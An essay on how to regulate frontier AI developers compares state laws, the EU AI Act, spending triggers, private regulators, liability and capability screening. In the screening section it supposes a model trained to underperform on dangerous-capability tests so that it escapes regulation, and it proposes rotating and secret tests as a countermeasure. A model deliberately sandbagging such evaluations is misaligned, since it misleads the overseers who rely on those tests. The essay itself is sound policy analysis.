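New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two thresholds but exempts universities doing academic research, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations, according to BillTrack50's summary. The state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will enforce the law and can write further rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

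In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require a yearly independent audit of large AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits begin in 2028. Under the Senate's text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the audit's result.

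These laws put little burden on small companies, but they also require fairly little of large ones. California's law gives the state no power to block a dangerous model. The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has obeyed the law, which includes following its own framework, so the audit is easier to pass if the framework promises little.

The European Union's AI Act has a lower compute threshold and no revenue threshold. The Act presumes "systemic risk" in any general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, according to guidelines from the European Commission (2025). The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's ordinary paperwork, but not if their model has systemic risk.

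The EU's threshold is also more flexible. The Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, using criteria listed in the European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024), such as the model's size and the quality of its training data. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The American threshold is ten times the European one, so a model can cross only the European one. If a model uses 400 billion weights for each token, training it on 30 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³ = 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU would presume that this model poses systemic risk, but none of the three state laws would cover it.

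| Law | Who is caught | Who is exempt | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Developers below the compute line | Safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Same two thresholds | Developers below the compute line; universities doing academic research | Similar to California's, plus a disclosure statement and fees for large developers |
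| Illinois SB 315 | Same two thresholds | Developers below the compute line | Similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit and fees for large developers |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or of models the Commission designates | Developers of other models, and those who show that theirs poses no systemic risk | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |

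Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, because developers offer their leading models across the country. The thresholds these states choose therefore matter nationwide. Frazier's *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026) reports that start-ups dispute that the revenue threshold spares them extra compliance work. One possible reason is that large customers ask every supplier for the same documents, whether or not the law requires them.

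### Regulating companies instead of models

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold covers more small companies whose models are no longer remarkable. It can also miss models built with new methods. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier but gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run.

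*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers rather than particular models. The rules would apply once a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount. They would cover the company's conduct as a whole, including how it protects research secrets and whether it watches for employees who might sabotage its safety systems. Such rules could have applied to the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

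A spending trigger is also better than a revenue trigger at identifying well-funded newcomers. A company that has raised $2 billion from investors but sold nothing has no revenue, so the state laws would not treat it as large. But it would exceed a $1 billion spending threshold if it spent most of that money in a year.

Regulating the biggest spenders could miss a company that spends little but still builds something dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and that only five to ten American firms build them. They would also keep some rules for particular models and uses. Their reply is convincing for the first appearance of a dangerous ability, but less so for its later spread. Ball expects the cost of a given capability to fall about tenfold in a year. At that rate, an ability that cost $1 billion to develop would cost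 $10 million two years later. Regulating the biggest spenders would give society a warning, but it would not control the ability once it became cheap.

### Competing private regulators

A single testing agency might have a long queue. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, propose to avoid this by letting several private regulators compete. The government would set the required result, license and audit regulators that could achieve it, and require every AI company to hire one. A start-up could choose a regulator with a cheaper or faster method, as long as that method met the government's standard.

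*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), an updated version of the proposal, argues that governments struggle to turn laws into technical tests, while standards written by industry leave political choices to people whom voters cannot remove. Under the scheme, governments would choose the goals and specialist regulators would choose the methods. Clark worked at OpenAI when he first proposed the scheme and now works at Anthropic, so his employer would be one of the regulators' customers.

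The main danger is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge this and discuss two warnings from other industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to risky securities from banks that paid them for the ratings. American aviation authorities relied partly on Boeing's own staff to certify the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed. Clark and Hadfield reply that a government can design the market to resist capture and collusion, and find more hopeful lessons in the private certification of medical devices and the regulation of British lawyers.

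Their reply depends on the government being able to tell a good regulator from a bad one. It can do this when failures are common, such as banks approving fraudulent payments, but catastrophes are so rare that even a lax regulator would usually have a clean record. The government could instead plant flaws in test models and count how many each regulator found. If one found 16 of 20 and another found 6, the second should probably lose its licence, even if none of its clients had ever had an accident.

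### Liability for harm

Another approach is to make developers pay for the damage their models cause. Companies wouldn't have to wait for a licence, and they would have a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of. SB 1047, a California bill that OpenAI opposed and the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let the state's attorney general seek damages if a developer's lack of reasonable care led to mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

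Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harms larger than it could pay for. Suppose a $5 million precaution would reduce the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point. It would prevent an average of $100 million in harm, far more than it costs. But a start-up with $100 million in assets can lose only that much, so the precaution would save it an average of just $1 million. The start-up would do better financially to skip the precaution, whereas a company that could pay the full $10 billion would do better to buy it.

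Compulsory insurance would partly solve this problem. For $1 billion of cover, an insurer would need at least $1 million a year from a developer with a 0.1% annual risk of a claim that large, and $10 million from one with a 1% risk. The careless company would pay more, whatever its size. But insurers would have to estimate these risks with almost no history, and they might overcharge newcomers because they knew less about them. A public testing agency could reduce this disadvantage by giving insurers the same information about every developer.

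Courts would also have to decide who was responsible when a criminal misused a model. Ball would let developers volunteer for certification by a private body that the government oversees, which would protect them from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. This would give companies a strong reason to accept inspection, but some victims would be unable to sue the developer.

Certification could also favour closed models. Ball lists monitoring users as a possible safeguard and notes that developers of open-weight models often cannot do it. If every certifier required monitoring, developers who could not do it would get no protection from lawsuits. But Ball wants several certifiers with different methods, so one could instead require an open-weight developer to show that testers could not restore a dangerous ability the developer had removed.

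Protection from liability should at least be hard to earn. SB 3444, an Illinois bill, would protect developers from liability for critical harms unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly, so it would cover ordinary carelessness. To qualify, developers would have to publish a safety protocol and meet other conditions, but publishing a protocol is much easier than passing an inspection.

### When a small developer builds something dangerous

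No approach based on size deals well with a small developer whose model is unusually dangerous. California's SB 53 acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need more legislation. It also requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year.

New York came closer to dealing with the problem in the original version of its RAISE Act. That version covered distilled models, but the final one does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The original applied to a distilled model only if the computing cost more than $5 million, so it would have exempted most hobbyists and academics. Leaving out distilled models also exempts the companies most likely to copy a dangerous ability cheaply.

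The table below shows how different triggers would apply to four invented models. The spending trigger is $1 billion a year, and the capability trigger covers any model that fails a test for dangerous abilities.

| Model | State laws | Spending trigger | EU AI Act | Capability trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous; 2 × 10²⁶ operations; developer spends $2 billion a year but has no revenue | Basic duties only | Covered | Covered | Covered |
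| Dangerous; 3 × 10²⁵ operations; developer has $40 million in revenue and spends $60 million | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Dangerous; distilled with 10²⁴ operations by the same small developer | Exempt | Exempt | Covered only if the Commission designates it | Covered |
| Harmless; 2 × 10²⁶ operations; developer has $20 billion in revenue and spends $5 billion | All duties | Covered | Covered unless the developer shows that it poses no systemic risk | Exempt |

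Only the capability trigger covers all three dangerous models and exempts the harmless one. But nobody knows whether a model is dangerous until someone tests it. Fully assessing every model would be expensive and would burden the small companies that the other triggers are meant to spare. Developers would also struggle to know in advance which rules they would face.

A regulator could reduce the cost by screening models cheaply first. Suppose developers release 200 fairly capable models in a year, of which 2 are dangerous. Suppose also that a quick automated test costs $50,000 per model, detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. On average it would flag about 12 models for a full assessment at $5 million each. Screening and assessment together would cost about $70 million, compared with $1 billion for fully assessing all 200. If the government paid for the screening,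 a start-up with a harmless model would usually pay nothing.

Screening would still miss some dangerous models, and a developer might train its model to do badly on the tests. Changing the tests often and keeping some of them secret would help. Open-weight models would need screening before publication.

This is the best way to handle the small-developer problem within one country. Large developers could still have extra duties based on their spending, such as admitting embedded evaluators, because they are likely to be the first to build models with new dangers. But a developer's size should not determine whether it may release a model that fails the test.

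### Who should decide

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that company heads should not set the pace of AI development. He believes Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his good intentions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf accuses him of favouring only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage and of trusting the industry to regulate itself.

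The second charge goes too far, because Amodei had already asked in June for the government to have the power to block models. Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is stronger. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors inside banks, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose large fines. He thinks voluntary evaluators would end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

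Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators earning a fifth of that would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were assessing, while paying them a similar salary would require money from people who had invested in Anthropic.

A government could afford to fund evaluators. Paying 200 of them $400,000 each would cost $80 million a year, less than 0.2% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Illinois and New York already plan to charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws. A government could add the evaluators' pay to that charge and distribute the money itself, so that no evaluator depended on a particular company.

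Who appoints the auditor matters as much as who pays. In Illinois, as with Accenture's contract at Anthropic, the developer decides whether to rehire the auditor. The state could remove most of the auditor's incentive to please the developer by assigning auditors itself and rotating them every few years. It could also make evaluators wait, say, two years before joining a company they had assessed, although that would make the job less attractive to the experts needed to do it.

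Governments can abuse this power too, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models came with few rules. A testing authority would need published standards and some protection from political pressure, such as fixed terms for its leaders. It could consult AI companies about technical questions, but none of them should vote on whether a competitor's model passes.

### A checklist for proposed restrictions

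Anyone considering a restriction on AI developers can ask six questions about it, whoever proposed it:

1. **Is there evidence of the danger?** Someone without a stake in the outcome should be able to test the model and get a similar result. A forecast by the company that wants the rule is not enough. Frazier complains that many state AI laws also fail to provide for collecting data on whether they work.
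2. **Does the same standard apply to everyone?** If the proposer's own model got the same test result, it should face the same limit. An exemption for small developers is reasonable if their models are less dangerous, but not if they are merely small.
3. **Is this the least restrictive rule that would work?** A developer might be able to remove one dangerous ability and publish the rest of the model. If a three-month delay would give defenders enough time, a permanent ban is excessive.
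4. **Does someone independent make the decision?** No developer should choose or directly pay the people who judge its models or those of its rivals.
5. **Can the developer appeal?** It should see the evidence and have a different body review the decision quickly, since a start-up could run out of money while it waits. The EU's system only partly meets this standard. A developer can ask for a new assessment of a designated model if it has new reasons, according to the text of the Act published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, but the Commission that made the designation also decides the request. The developer can otherwise go to court, which is slow.
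6. **When does the restriction end?** Frazier recommends sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it. A restriction on a particular model should also lapse once equally capable models are freely available, because by then it mainly holds back that model's developer.
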